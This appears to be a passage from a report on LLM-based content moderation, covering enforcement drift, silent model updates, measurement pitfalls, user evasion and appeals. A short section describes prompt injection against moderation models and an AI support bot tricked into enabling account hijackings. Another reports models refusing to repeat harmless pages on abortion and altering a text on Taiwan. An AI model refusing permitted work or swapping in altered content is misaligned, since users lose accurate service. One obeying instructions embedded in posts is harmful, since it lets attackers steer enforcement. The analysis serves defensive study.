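A fault in ordinary software can have the same effect. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives at Meta "during a very brief period". People learned about it from a sentence in a report the following March, and the company did not explain what the bug was, how long it lasted or whether an LLM was involved. In the previous quarter, Meta was wrongly removing about 570,000 pieces of content a day. If the bug doubled that number, it would have added about 570,000 wrongful removals in one day, or about 4 million in a week. Even a full week of doubled mistakes would lower precision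 for the quarter by less than one percentage point.

Shared errors are, however, easier to find and fix than independent ones. One change to a prompt may correct a thousand identical mistakes, whereas independent mistakes have to be corrected one by one. Shared errors also show up in very small samples. Before a model acts on a large batch of similar posts, a platform could have people check ten of them at random. If half of the planned removals are wrong, the chance that all ten look right is one in 1,024. If only 10% are wrong and the errors are scattered, ten checks will miss them about a third of the time. A platform could also try a new prompt or model on a small share of posts first, and stop automatically if removals of any one kind suddenly jumped. People or a different model have to do the checking.

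## How enforcement drifts from the written policy

Enforcement drifts when how a platform applies its rules changes over time without anyone deciding that it should. This can be harder to notice than a bug that suddenly doubles the platform's mistakes.

Suppose a platform removed 1,000 posts a day for selling drugs in January and 1,500 a day in June. The increase could have any of four causes:

- The policy changed. The team may have banned praise for drugs as well as sales, so that the post crediting mushrooms with more than ten years of therapy now breaks the rule.
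- The reviewers or their labels changed. A new training course may have taught reviewers to treat the electric plug emoji as an offer of drugs, although the rule is the same.
- The model or its prompt changed. An engineer may have switched to a newer model that flags more of the doubtful posts.
- The content changed. More people may be selling drugs on the platform.

A company decides what people may post only when it changes its policy. It usually chooses a new model for its cost or accuracy, and any effect on particular users' posts is incidental.

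The platform can tell these causes apart if it has kept some of January's posts. Reviewers can relabel those posts without seeing the earlier answers, and engineers can run the current system on them.

| Cause | Reviewers relabel the old posts | Current system runs on the old posts | Live figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | New answers where the rule changed | New answers once the prompt or training data catches up | A step at a known date, in the categories concerned |
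| Reviewers or labels | New answers under the same rule | Same answers | Measured prevalence and precision move, but automated removals don't |
| Model or prompt | Same answers | New answers | Removals move, and prevalence may follow |
| Content | Same answers | Same answers | Reports, removals and prevalence may all move |

The pattern is rarely this clear. If reviewers also make enforcement decisions, or if their labels train the model, a change in reviewers will eventually change removals too. Companies also change several things at once, as Meta did in January 2025.

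### How practice departs from the text

Platforms departed from their written rules long before LLMs, partly by making exceptions. Under the newsworthiness allowance from the Colombian protest case, Meta documented 44 exceptions between June 2024 and June 2025, 20 of them for politicians.

Forty-four posts hardly affect any average, but they can matter as precedents. If staff repeatedly excuse one kind of post, they are in practice applying a looser rule to it, while front-line reviewers and models still apply the written one. The politicians' share doesn't prove favouritism, since their posts are more likely to be news. The policy team can still decide whether to write the pattern into the rule or keep correcting the same decision one post at a time.

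Reviewer guidelines can also change while the public text stays the same. After violent content rose on Facebook in the spring of 2025, Meta responded in part by "enhancing our enforcement guidance", but did not describe the new guidance. The change may well have been an improvement, but a user comparing the Community Standards before and after could not have learned which posts it affected. A line added to a policy prompt also changes enforcement without changing the public text, and it is even easier to overlook.

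Penalties can outlast the policy behind them, because a ban issued under an old rule stays in place until somebody lifts it. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would continue to review banned accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, partly to avoid enforcing "policies that no longer exist". It didn't say how many outdated bans it had found. In March 2026 it changed its rules again, so that it would remove content about QAnon and Antifa that also contained signs of a threat. Anyone it had banned under an earlier version would presumably stay banned until a reviewer looked at the account.

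A model trained on a company's past decisions can also preserve old policy, because some of those decisions will follow rules that the company has since repealed. Meta's hate speech decisions from 2024, for example, would include many removals of insults that the company has allowed since January 2025. If the team recorded the policy version with every decision, then after a rule change it could list the bans to reconsider and the training examples to relabel.

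### When the measurement changes

The figures a company uses to watch for drift can also drift. Meta's reported prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook has moved for several reasons since 2024. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes an increase that year to better training for the people who label samples.

| Period | Reported prevalence | Meta's explanation |
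|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | Rose | Better training in labelling |
| First quarter of 2025 | Rose to about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Rose | The effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Reached 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and workflows |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Fell to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
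| Second quarter of 2026 | Rose to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Part of the recorded increase in violence on Facebook was probably real, but part of it came from reviewers recognizing violations they would previously have missed, which would mean the earlier figures were too low. A reader who saw only the numbers would overestimate how much more violent Facebook had become.

Nudity on Instagram is an even clearer case. Its reported prevalence rose in the second, third and fourth quarters of 2025, and Meta attributed all three increases wholly or largely to changes in how it measured prevalence. For the second quarter, Meta said there was "no actual increase in views" of violating content. In the fourth, the figure rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta again attributed this to reviewer training and workflows. These explanations are plausible, but Meta did not publish a sample labelled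 using both the old and new methods, which would have let outsiders check them.

Meta published the first prevalence figures that were due to reflect the use of AI in measurement with its *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026). The measured prevalence of violent content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events, which may well be the whole explanation, but a new measuring tool would also affect both networks. Meta could check this by labeling one period's sample with both the old and the new method and publishing both results.

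A small change in labelling can have a large effect because violations are so rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures prevalence and give a formula for the effect of labelling errors:

measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true prevalence, r is the share of violations that the labeller recognizes, and f is the share of harmless content that it wrongly labels as violating. If θ is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%, measured prevalence is about 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. If a new labeller halves f to 0.05%, measured prevalence falls to 0.14%, a drop of about a quarter, even though users see the same content as before.

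A company that knows r and f can correct the measured figure by subtracting f and then dividing by r − f. But it has to estimate f very accurately, and an f of 0.1% means one error in a thousand harmless posts.

### Models that check their own work

Using one model both to enforce a policy and to measure violations creates a worse problem. Suppose people post 1,000 violations and the model removes the 700 it detects, leaving 300 up. If the same model then labels a sample of the remaining posts, it finds no violations, because it has already removed every post it classifies as one. If it labels a sample of its removals, it classifies all of them as violations. The platform therefore reports a prevalence of zero and a precision of 100%. If a later version detects only 500, the platform still reports the same figures, even though missed violations have risen from 300 to 500.

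A real system would look less perfect, because the measuring model would find some violations. LLM answers vary a little between runs, and a platform may enforce only above a high threshold or only on reported posts. But the model would still miss whatever it had missed when enforcing. When Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would help measure prevalence, it did not say whether that AI was related to the models that enforce its policies.

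*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, which closes at the end of 2026. Developers used Perspective to filter toxic text out of training data, and researchers then used it to grade the resulting models. Perspective flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, so the filter removed them from the training data. A model that inherited this bias could still score well, because Perspective was also the grader.

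Pinterest separates enforcement from measurement. Its enforcement models help choose which posts to sample, so that the sample contains enough violations, and Pinterest corrects for this selection when it calculates how common violations are. A separate LLM labels the posts using a policy prompt, and its labels never trigger a removal. Before using the LLM for a policy, the team compares its labels with the majority vote of three people. Afterwards, people continue to label a random part of each day's sample.

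The human check is meant to catch violations that both models miss, so it has to include posts that neither flagged. Reviewing only the cases where the models disagree would leave those violations out.

### A summer of refusals

Outsiders can repeatedly give a public model the same text, though they can't run a platform's enforcement system on old posts. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) used this method from July to September 2025 to test GPT-4.1, GPT-5 (after its August release), DeepSeek's chat model in English and Chinese, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free tool that flags harmful text.

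Dai and colleagues tested the systems on 3,121 Wikipedia pages covering 421 topics. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, which polls the public on social issues, and the other 20 were subjects that censors often suppress on the Chinese web. They used a fixed version of each page so that the content would stay the same. Every two weeks, they gave each chat model the text after the prompt "repeat after me:" or its Chinese equivalent, and counted how often it refused. Every week, they gave the moderation endpoint the text alone.

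| System | Share of pages refused or flagged | Pages with different results in different runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 173 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 3 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 7 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 62 |

The moderation endpoint did not change between OpenAI's public updates, so its results for 92 pages were presumably inconsistent because Dai and colleagues also had results from an older version. The chat models did change between updates. From August 18 to September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such increase. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards. OpenAI had announced no change on either subject.

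These jumps involve very few pages. The 20% for abortion was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Dai and colleagues chose about ten pages per topic, so the change on Israel was probably from two pages to six. Each run included only one attempt per page, so chance could explain some of the change.

To check, they ran four pages 100 more times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it in other ways the other 12 times. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular runs. A model that refuses a page three times in four would repeat it three times in a row less than 2% of the time, so its behaviour had probably changed. Without 100 runs from before September, it is hard to know when or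 by how much.

The cause is even less certain. Dai and colleagues note that the Texas legislature passed a bill on abortion medication that same week, but they have no evidence of a connection and treat it as speculation.

The fall in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is weak evidence that OpenAI relaxed its treatment of sensitive subjects. Dai and colleagues take it as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less, but text length was a stated reason in 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2% of pages for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Length may not have been the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated many longer pages.

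The count also leaves out cases where a model avoids a request without openly refusing. GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or cut out passages, and DeepSeek replaced a text about Taiwan with one calling it an "inalienable part of China". If developers train models to do this instead of refusing, the refusal rate will fall even if the models withhold just as much.

The study shows that a model's treatment of one subject can change while its overall rate looks steady. It tested what models would repeat, so it doesn't show that they would have judged users' posts differently. To notice such a change, a platform would need to track its results by topic, which a large company could afford. Dai and colleagues estimate that running the chat models every week would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, though repeating every prompt 100 times would cost 100 times as much.

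### The same name, a different model

A platform that rents a model usually selects it by name, and the developer can change which model that name refers to. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat`, the name Dai and colleagues used, referred to ten successive releases over 19 months, so a customer who never changed its settings would have used ten different models.

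The usual protection is to pin a version, which means requesting a dated model instead of whichever is current. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer some kind of version label, but only five document one that customers can pin. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one in the developer's published safety tests.

A pinned version may not be completely stable either. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) gave the same dated version of GPT-4.1 identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, 5,400 times each. The model had to decide how much to invest in a start-up whose founder's name and university varied. The overall pattern of bias differed significantly between the two years (p = 0.005). For instance, the advantage for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth. But no single effect changed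 significantly under the strictest test, and a repeat five weeks later detected no change.

This is decent evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show what. OpenAI may have altered the model, or only the settings and filters around it. The 2025 records also lack the version label that OpenAI's system would have returned with each answer, so Facchini had to identify the model version from the code that sent the requests. Because the change was in investment decisions rather than moderation, a platform can infer little about its own risk from the size of the change.

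Pinning also works only while the developer keeps the version available. Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, three were unavailable through the same service a year later. The old DeepSeek model had favoured elite founders mostly by giving them more money, while its successor favoured them by funding them much more often. If a moderation model changed like this, a team that watched only for the old model's mistakes could miss the new ones. A platform can avoid forced changes by downloading a model such as CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard and running it on its own machines.

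The instructions around a model can change even when the developer documents no new version. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in October 2025, Grok 4's website gave a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science scores between 10 and 92. Two weeks later, the scores were all between 70 and 75. The version that developers use averaged about 25 both times. xAI had documented no new version, and the likely cause was a change to the website's configuration.

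An unannounced update can greatly change a moderation tool's decisions, as happened with Perspective API. In a 2023 test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A platform that removed everything Perspective scored as toxic would have enforced its policy very differently with the later version, even if the written policy had stayed the same.

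### How to catch a change

A platform can test for changes in its model by running it regularly on a reference set, which has to be large. Suppose a system's error rate is 10% and the team wants to notice if it rises to 12%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). If it compares two separate samples, the number of cases in each is

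n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88] / (0.12 − 0.10)²

or about 3,800. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take only about 680 cases per sample, because the required number falls with the square of the difference.

Doing this for ten rules in each of 20 languages would take 760,000 cases per round. Even if nothing had changed, about ten of the 200 comparisons would raise a false alarm. Most teams will have to settle for detecting only large changes in less widely used languages, or use an LLM to label more cases and have people check it. Measuring changes in very rare errors takes even larger samples. Confirming that a labeller's false positive rate had fallen from 0.1% to 0.05%, as in the prevalence example, would take about 47,000 harmless posts in each sample.

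Testing the old and new systems on the same posts requires fewer posts than testing them on separate samples, because differences between the samples no longer add noise. Suppose the new model gets 4% of posts wrong that the old one got right, and gets 2% right that the old one got wrong. The error rate rises by two percentage points, and the team needs only about 1,200 posts to detect the change.

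This is one reason to run a new model in parallel with the old one on live posts before it makes real decisions, so that people can check the posts on which the two disagree. Rechecking only the cases where the old model was unsure is probably not enough. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that, in six updates of downloadable models, the old model's low confidence did not fully account for the questions that only the new model got wrong, and it was less informative on harder tasks. The tests used general knowledge, mathematics and code, not moderation, but it would be risky to assume that moderation is easier.

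Changes to the prompt need the same test. When Majumdar and colleagues gave two models increasingly detailed versions of Bluesky's policy, the decision stayed the same for 95% and 96% of random posts. Roughly 1–2% of the posts went from flagged to unflagged when the prompt included the reasons behind the rules. That is a large change relative to the number of violations, because only 2.7% of the posts were unsafe by the researchers' labels.

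To trace a change in enforcement, a team needs a record of the versions in use at the time. Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest stores the policy, prompt and model versions with each day's labels. When a weekly figure moves by more than chance would explain, the system alerts someone, who has the same posts relabelled and sends those that most affected the figure to experts. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a relative change of 5–6.5%.

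A dated prompt also helps the policy team tell which changes in enforcement came from decisions about the rules. If the team approved new wording on March 3 and removals rose on March 4, the wording is the likely cause. If removals rose on a day when nothing in the record changed, the team should check whether the content changed or ask the model's developer whether the model did. The developer's records may not help much, since none of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample ties its content policy to a particular version of its model.

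### Why reference sets go stale

A reference set becomes less useful as the platform changes, and the simplest such change is a new policy. When Meta began allowing allegations of mental illness based on sexual orientation, any reference answer that called them violations became wrong, and a model would have lost points for following the new rule correctly.

Content also changes, partly because people rephrase their posts to avoid removal. Suppose a model finds 90% of the drug offers in a reference set from January. By June, a tenth of all offers use a new code phrase, and the model misses all of those. Its recall on live posts has fallen to 81%, but its score on the January set is still 90%.

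Such changes can be hard to see in overall statistics. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a method for updating toxicity classifiers, notes that one kind of abuse can become more common or change in vocabulary while the text on a platform as a whole hardly changes. A team that compared only the average post in January and June might conclude that its reference set was still representative. DriftGuard therefore also monitors particular kinds of harm, such as attacks on identity groups and coded language.

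A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If engineers revise a prompt until it scores well on the same 3,800 cases, they will fit some of its wording to those cases, and the score will overstate how well the system handles new posts. The problem is worse if the cases get into a model's training data. Hiding part of the set from the prompt writers delays the loss of reliability, but every decision based on the hidden part reveals a little about it.

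Replacing the whole set regularly would solve these problems, but if the error rate then rose from 10% to 12%, the team couldn't tell whether the model had got worse or the cases had got harder. It is better to keep a fixed core for testing the model and draw a random sample of live posts each month to track changes in the content. If the score falls only on the monthly sample, the content or the people labelling it have probably changed. Having the current reviewers relabel some of the core without seeing the old answers would help show which.

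## How users adapt to the enforcement system

Some of the changes that make a reference set go stale are deliberate. When a platform enforces a rule, people notice which posts disappear, and some change how they post. The platform then revises its rule or model, and people start testing the new version.

Instagram went through this cycle with posts that promote eating disorders. After it banned 17 tags that marked such posts, people invented variants and used them more often than the originals. Posts under the new tags were also more extreme, according to research by Chancellor and colleagues summarized in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019). The cycle was still going years later. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how these communities also signal through images and sound, which text-only filters can't detect.

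Bans don't always backfire like this. In 2015 Reddit closed several communities devoted to hate, and the members who stayed on the site cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, according to another study in the 2019 summary. Users can replace a banned tag in seconds, but they need much longer to rebuild a community. The 80% figure excludes people who left Reddit, who may have taken their hate speech elsewhere.

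On Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, users can adapt to enforcement in less than a minute. The chat filter replaces blocked words with hash signs, so the sender immediately sees which part of the message failed. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik et al., 2026) collected about 2 million messages from four games and closely examined 12,612 of them, from 94 users whom the filter had blocked repeatedly. These users often reworded a blocked message, and some tried variations until one got through. The study selected users who seemed likely to evade the filter, so it shows how people adapt but not how many do.

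The filter blocked all or part of about 88,000 messages, most from a small share of users. It also seemed to evaluate each message separately, and so missed harm that emerged over a conversation. Using a model to monitor every conversation would be expensive, so Kaushik and colleagues suggest reserving a slower, better model for users whom the filter has already blocked many times.

### Who adapts, and why

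Many people who work around a filter aren't trying to break the rules. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), a study of TikTok, ten altered tags related to eating disorders appeared 636 times, at least 337 of them alongside the ordinary tag for recovery. Some of the ten were misspelled recovery tags, which raises the second count, and a tag doesn't prove what a video contains. But *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) used GPT-4 to summarize the descriptions of videos with such tags, and recovery and mutual support were common themes there too.

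These users are trying to avoid false positives. If a platform also banned the altered tags, it would silence the same people again. It would do better to treat harmless posts under altered spellings as a sign that the original ban was too broad.

Committed rule-breakers, such as the Roblox users who kept rewording blocked insults, know roughly what the rule forbids and want to do it anyway. Most of them probably have few accounts and little money, so the threat of losing an account can deter them.

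Organized groups can treat a lost account as a business expense. Meta took down 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in 2025. When its detection of fake celebrity endorsements improved, user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. Scammers then increasingly posed as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identities are harder for victims to check, according to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). The celebrities benefited, but the 80% drop overstates the improvement for victims because some of the scams continued under other identities.

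The same rule change therefore affects these groups very differently. If Instagram blocked the electric plug emoji, someone selling phone chargers might lose a few sales before working out what had happened. A well-organized drug network would switch to another symbol and tell its customers.

### What coded language costs its users

Coded language is common in at least some of the material that gets past moderation. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video apps. At least 11% of them used established code words in their titles, captions, on-screen text or speech. The sample included only videos that the apps were still recommending, so it doesn't show how often code words get a video past moderation.

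Users who disguise their wording to get past a filter must still make themselves understood by their audience. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, measured this tradeoff with 20 false statements about COVID-19, all of which GPT-4o had classified as misinformation. They altered each statement in seven ways, each to five degrees, producing 700 versions. Seven language models then judged whether each version was misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to reconstruct the altered words.

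Heavier disguise significantly reduced detection in 45 of the 49 combinations of model and disguise, but it also obscured the meaning. With the disguise that worked best against GPT-4o-mini, half of the statements escaped detection after an average of about 2.7 words were altered. After a single alteration, the model could recover the original word only about 40% of the time. A lighter disguise that the model could easily read was much less effective for evasion, and GPT-4o-mini still caught more than 80% of the statements at that disguise's heaviest level.

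The reading test used models instead of people and required them to recover almost exactly the original word, whereas a person may need only the gist. Fillies and colleagues also note that people who share a background can understand much heavier disguises. Coded language is therefore little trouble for a dealer with regular customers, but it is a greater obstacle for a scammer who has to reach strangers, so platforms have some advantage against the people who most need a large audience.

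### Copies and networks that come back

People can also get around hash-matching and blocklists, which detect known files and web addresses, by using slightly altered versions. In Taiwan, scammers imitated the parcel-delivery pages of well-known convenience stores and registered a new variant of the web address as soon as Meta blocked an old one. Meta blocked more than 10,000 of these addresses. Because scammers could keep replacing addresses blocked after reports, Meta also checked newly registered addresses against the scammers' pattern and caught some before anyone had used them.

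Whole networks also return after being removed. In a two-week effort in February 2025, Meta removed about 4,300 accounts, pages and other assets linked to one terrorist organization. It removed about 8,900 in total during 2025 and early 2026, so more than half of the removals came outside those two weeks. Some of these may have been older accounts that Meta had missed, but it also detected many attempts to return. Part of the group's earlier growth on Facebook and Instagram came from propaganda networks looking for new platforms when others changed their enforcement practices.

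The removals still seem to have had some effect. Members complained that daily operations were getting harder, and some wanted to leave Meta's apps before losing their accounts. Meta also targeted what the accounts had in common, such as links. One LLM-based system found just over 100 propaganda links in more than 10,000 comments and shares. Blocking a link stops every comment that uses it, including comments from accounts created later.

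It can be hard to tell whether a network has gone for good. Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign that Meta has tracked since 2022, stopped abruptly in late January 2026. It returned in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, shortly before an election there. The organizations behind it had also started several smaller campaigns with different methods. An assessment made in February would have greatly overestimated how well Meta's enforcement had worked.

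Some groups prepare for removals. Meta disabled about 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them dormant. It believes they were mass-produced in Pakistan and stored for later use. A dormant account has almost nothing for a moderation model to read. One clue was the accounts' Hindi names, which software had apparently generated in combinations that a native speaker would be very unlikely to use.

### Turning enforcement on a target

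People can also abuse the rules by reporting someone who hasn't broken them. Meta defines mass reporting as a coordinated effort to get accounts or content wrongly taken down. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam, which Meta removed in 2021, that targeted activists and other critics of the government. The network filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against its targets, mostly from real accounts and duplicates of them. The report doesn't give the number of critics who lost posts or accounts.

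OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a more recent case. A ChatGPT user had edited status reports on a Chinese campaign against critics at home and abroad, which appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Abusive reporting was one of its dozens of tactics; the fake accounts reported dissidents' accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). The operators also forged US court documents to get posts taken down, but never fully carried out that plan, according to Taiwan News. Much of this comes from the operators' own reports, which may exaggerate their activity.

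False reports can work even when reviewers are accurate. Suppose a reviewer wrongly removes 2% of the harmless posts that come up for review, and a network reports 100 harmless posts by one activist. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful removal is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. On average, the activist would lose two posts, which may be enough to get the account penalized. Without the reports, nobody would have reviewed most of those posts.

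The danger of coordinated reporting grows when a platform relies more on user reports, as Meta has for less severe violations since January 2025. LLMs could reduce this danger because they can review every reported post without fatigue and without treating the number of complaints as evidence. But if a model misreads an activist's dialect, it may remove many of that person's posts at once. LLMs can also write a thousand differently worded complaints, so platforms can no longer rely on identical text to detect a campaign. They could instead check each reporter's past accuracy and have a person review any sudden surge of reports before penalizing the reported account.

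### What LLMs change

An LLM's main advantage against users who disguise violations is that it can interpret new disguises without retraining. It may be able to work out an unfamiliar code word from the price and contact details around it, and if it can't, the policy team can add the word to the prompt. Meta reports that AI tools for understanding images let its investigators find some kinds of terrorist content about ten times faster.

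Meta says that in an early test, a system designed to protect people's login details stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught. This is good evidence that the earlier process had missed a lot. But Meta gives neither the total number of scam attempts nor the number of legitimate messages the system blocked, so we can't tell what share of scams it caught or how often it was wrong when it blocked a message. Scammers had also not yet had much time to adapt to the new system.

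LLMs bring a new weakness, because users can write a post to persuade the model to rule in their favor, or even include instructions to it, neither of which would work on a word list. Kath and colleagues cite research in which wording unrelated to the harm made an LLM judge rate a response as safer.

Platforms can limit this by telling the model to treat the post only as evidence and by running a separate detector for embedded instructions. Meta has such detectors for its AI products, but its threat report doesn't include a figure for attempts to manipulate its moderation models, so it is unclear how common these attempts are.

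The Instagram account hijackings that came to light in June 2026 are weak evidence about whether people can persuade a moderation model to make a wrong decision. Hackers broke into about 20,000 accounts by tricking Meta's AI support bot, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, but the bot helped people recover accounts and did not review posts. Meta blamed a bug in separate code, according to TechNadu's *Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hijacked via the Meta AI Support Tool Exploit*. The case is still a reason to limit what an AI tool can do without an independent check.

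If many platforms use the same model, a disguise that works on one may work on all of them. The seven models in the COVID-19 experiment were all generally weak against heavier disguise, but they failed at different levels of it, so using different models would help somewhat. If a model is downloadable, an attacker can test posts on a private copy without risking an account, but would still have to guess the platform's policy prompt and any other checks around the model.

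Attackers use LLMs too. Every influence network Meta describes in its 2026 threat report used generative AI in some form, and one commercial operation in Israel used it to automatically post comments that fit the conversation. Scammers who once sent thousands of people the same message, which was easy to match, can now cheaply send each person a different one.

Meta says it found these influence networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. An operator can easily use an LLM to reword a message a thousand times, but will find it harder to give a thousand accounts their own devices, histories and friends. Scammers also have to receive and launder money, which AI has not fully automated. A platform that replaced all its older detection with a model that reads posts would lose some of its best evidence.

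### Why a fixed test flatters the system

On a fixed test, the posts don't change in response to the system. Real violators can try again. Take a system that catches 90% of prohibited posts, and a person who rewords a blocked post until it gets through. If each version independently has a 10% chance of escaping, the chance of success within k attempts is

1 − 0.9ᵏ

If a system stops 90% of attempts to break a rule, about 65% of people who try ten times will get through at least once.

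If the platform closes an account after three blocked attempts, the person's chance of success falls to 27%. With ten spare accounts and 30 attempts, it rises to 96%, which helps explain why someone would stockpile half a million accounts. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which isn't quite true. A model may block every variation on one idea, which would lower the chance of success, but people also learn from failures and share what works, which would raise it.

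A fixed test can't reveal any of this. For example, a test set containing only the 20 original COVID-19 statements would not have shown that GPT-4o-mini missed 80% of them when one type of disguise was applied heavily.

A platform can measure the difference by repeatedly attacking its own system. Each month, a team of people or LLMs would get a fixed number of attempts to get prohibited posts past the current version. The platform would record how many attempts succeeded and how many it took to get the first success. After a fix, it would test new variations on the disguise the fix was meant to catch. It would also test harmless posts, because a hasty fix could easily block people recovering from eating disorders along with those who promote them. Kath and colleagues favour continuous testing of this kind over static benchmarks and describe a system in which LLM agents keep inventing new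 attacks. Such agents may miss tricks that depend on local slang or a shared joke, so the platform would also need examples from real users.

No system will stop every new disguise, so response time also matters. If violators find a new disguise every 60 days and the platform takes 30 days to catch each one, they have a working disguise half of the time. If the platform cuts its response time to three days, that share falls to 5%. But if LLMs also help violators find a new disguise every ten days, the share rises to 30%.

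Meta says it built a detector for attacks that use hidden instructions against AI systems in under a month, when such work used to take more than six. That is the time it took to build a security tool, so it is little evidence of how quickly Meta's moderation catches a new disguise. To measure that, a platform would have to search its old posts for the first use of the disguise and count the days until its system caught most new posts that used it.

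### Whether to publish the rules

Detailed public rules help people who want to comply, but they also show others how far they can go. Keydar and colleagues describe an old dispute in legal theory over how precise rules should be. Publishing clear rules in advance is part of the rule of law and lets people predict the consequences of their actions. But clear boundaries also let people "walk the line", while a vaguer standard may deter them from going near it. Some theorists reply that precision improves deterrence because it makes punishment more likely for harmful conduct and less likely for harmless conduct.

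An influence operation that Meta traced to France and Spain deliberately stayed just within the rules on political advertising. It built an audience with patriotic ads that had no political content, then posted political material to that audience without paying to promote it. About 184,200 accounts followed its pages. Meta removed the network under a different policy, which bans the coordinated use of false identities.

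Keeping the rule secret would probably not have stopped such a group for long. The Roblox users learned the filter's limits by watching what it blocked, and a group with staff and spare accounts can do this systematically. Honest users are much less likely to run experiments, so a secret rule hurts them most. If people who stay just inside a public rule still do serious harm, the platform should consider making the rule stricter.

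Secrecy is easier to justify for detection methods than for rules. People can avoid creating fake accounts without knowing which technical signals expose them. When Meta revealed that implausible Hindi names had helped expose the 575,000 accounts, it gave other platforms a useful clue but also told whoever made the accounts what to fix. Meta exchanges some information about scams privately with more than 95 partners, which lets others benefit with less risk of alerting the scammers.

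LLMs make it harder to separate the rules from the detection system, because a policy prompt both states the rule and helps detect violations. Publishing the full prompt would let attackers with a copy of the model practise evasion much more effectively, but keeping all of it secret could hide prohibitions that users can't learn about any other way. A reasonable compromise is to publish every definition, exception and borderline example that affects what people may post, and withhold the thresholds, account signals and instructions for resisting manipulation. Exact wording can still change some decisions, as the Spotify experiment found, so even careful users can't predict every result.

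## Appeals and the correction of errors

Suppose Instagram removes the photo of wrapped sweets, but the seller really is a baker. The baker appeals, and Instagram restores the photo a week later. The appeal has corrected one mistake, which is what most people expect an appeal to do. The process may also have been fair to the baker, if Instagram explained the removal, let the baker reply and had somebody consider the reply. Instagram may also have learned from the appeal that its system misreads the electric plug emoji, so that other bakers keep their photos.

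A platform can do one of these jobs and neglect the rest. If it restored every post on appeal, it would fix every appealed mistake, but it would also bring back drug offers and learn nothing about its system. It could hear the baker out and still decide wrongly. Or it could notice the pattern and correct its prompt without restoring the photos it had already removed.

### What the overturn rate hides

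Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 100,000 of them wrongly, an error rate of 10%. People appeal 5% of the wrongful removals (5,000 appeals) and 2% of the other 900,000 (18,000 appeals). Reviewers restore 80% of the wrongly removed posts that reach them and none of the others. In total, the platform receives 23,000 appeals and restores 4,000 posts.

The platform reverses 4,000 of the 23,000 decisions that users appeal, an overturn rate of about 17%. The restored posts make up 0.4% of its 1 million removals. Neither number measures the error rate, which is 10%. Of the 96,000 wrongly removed posts that stay down, 95,000 were never appealed.

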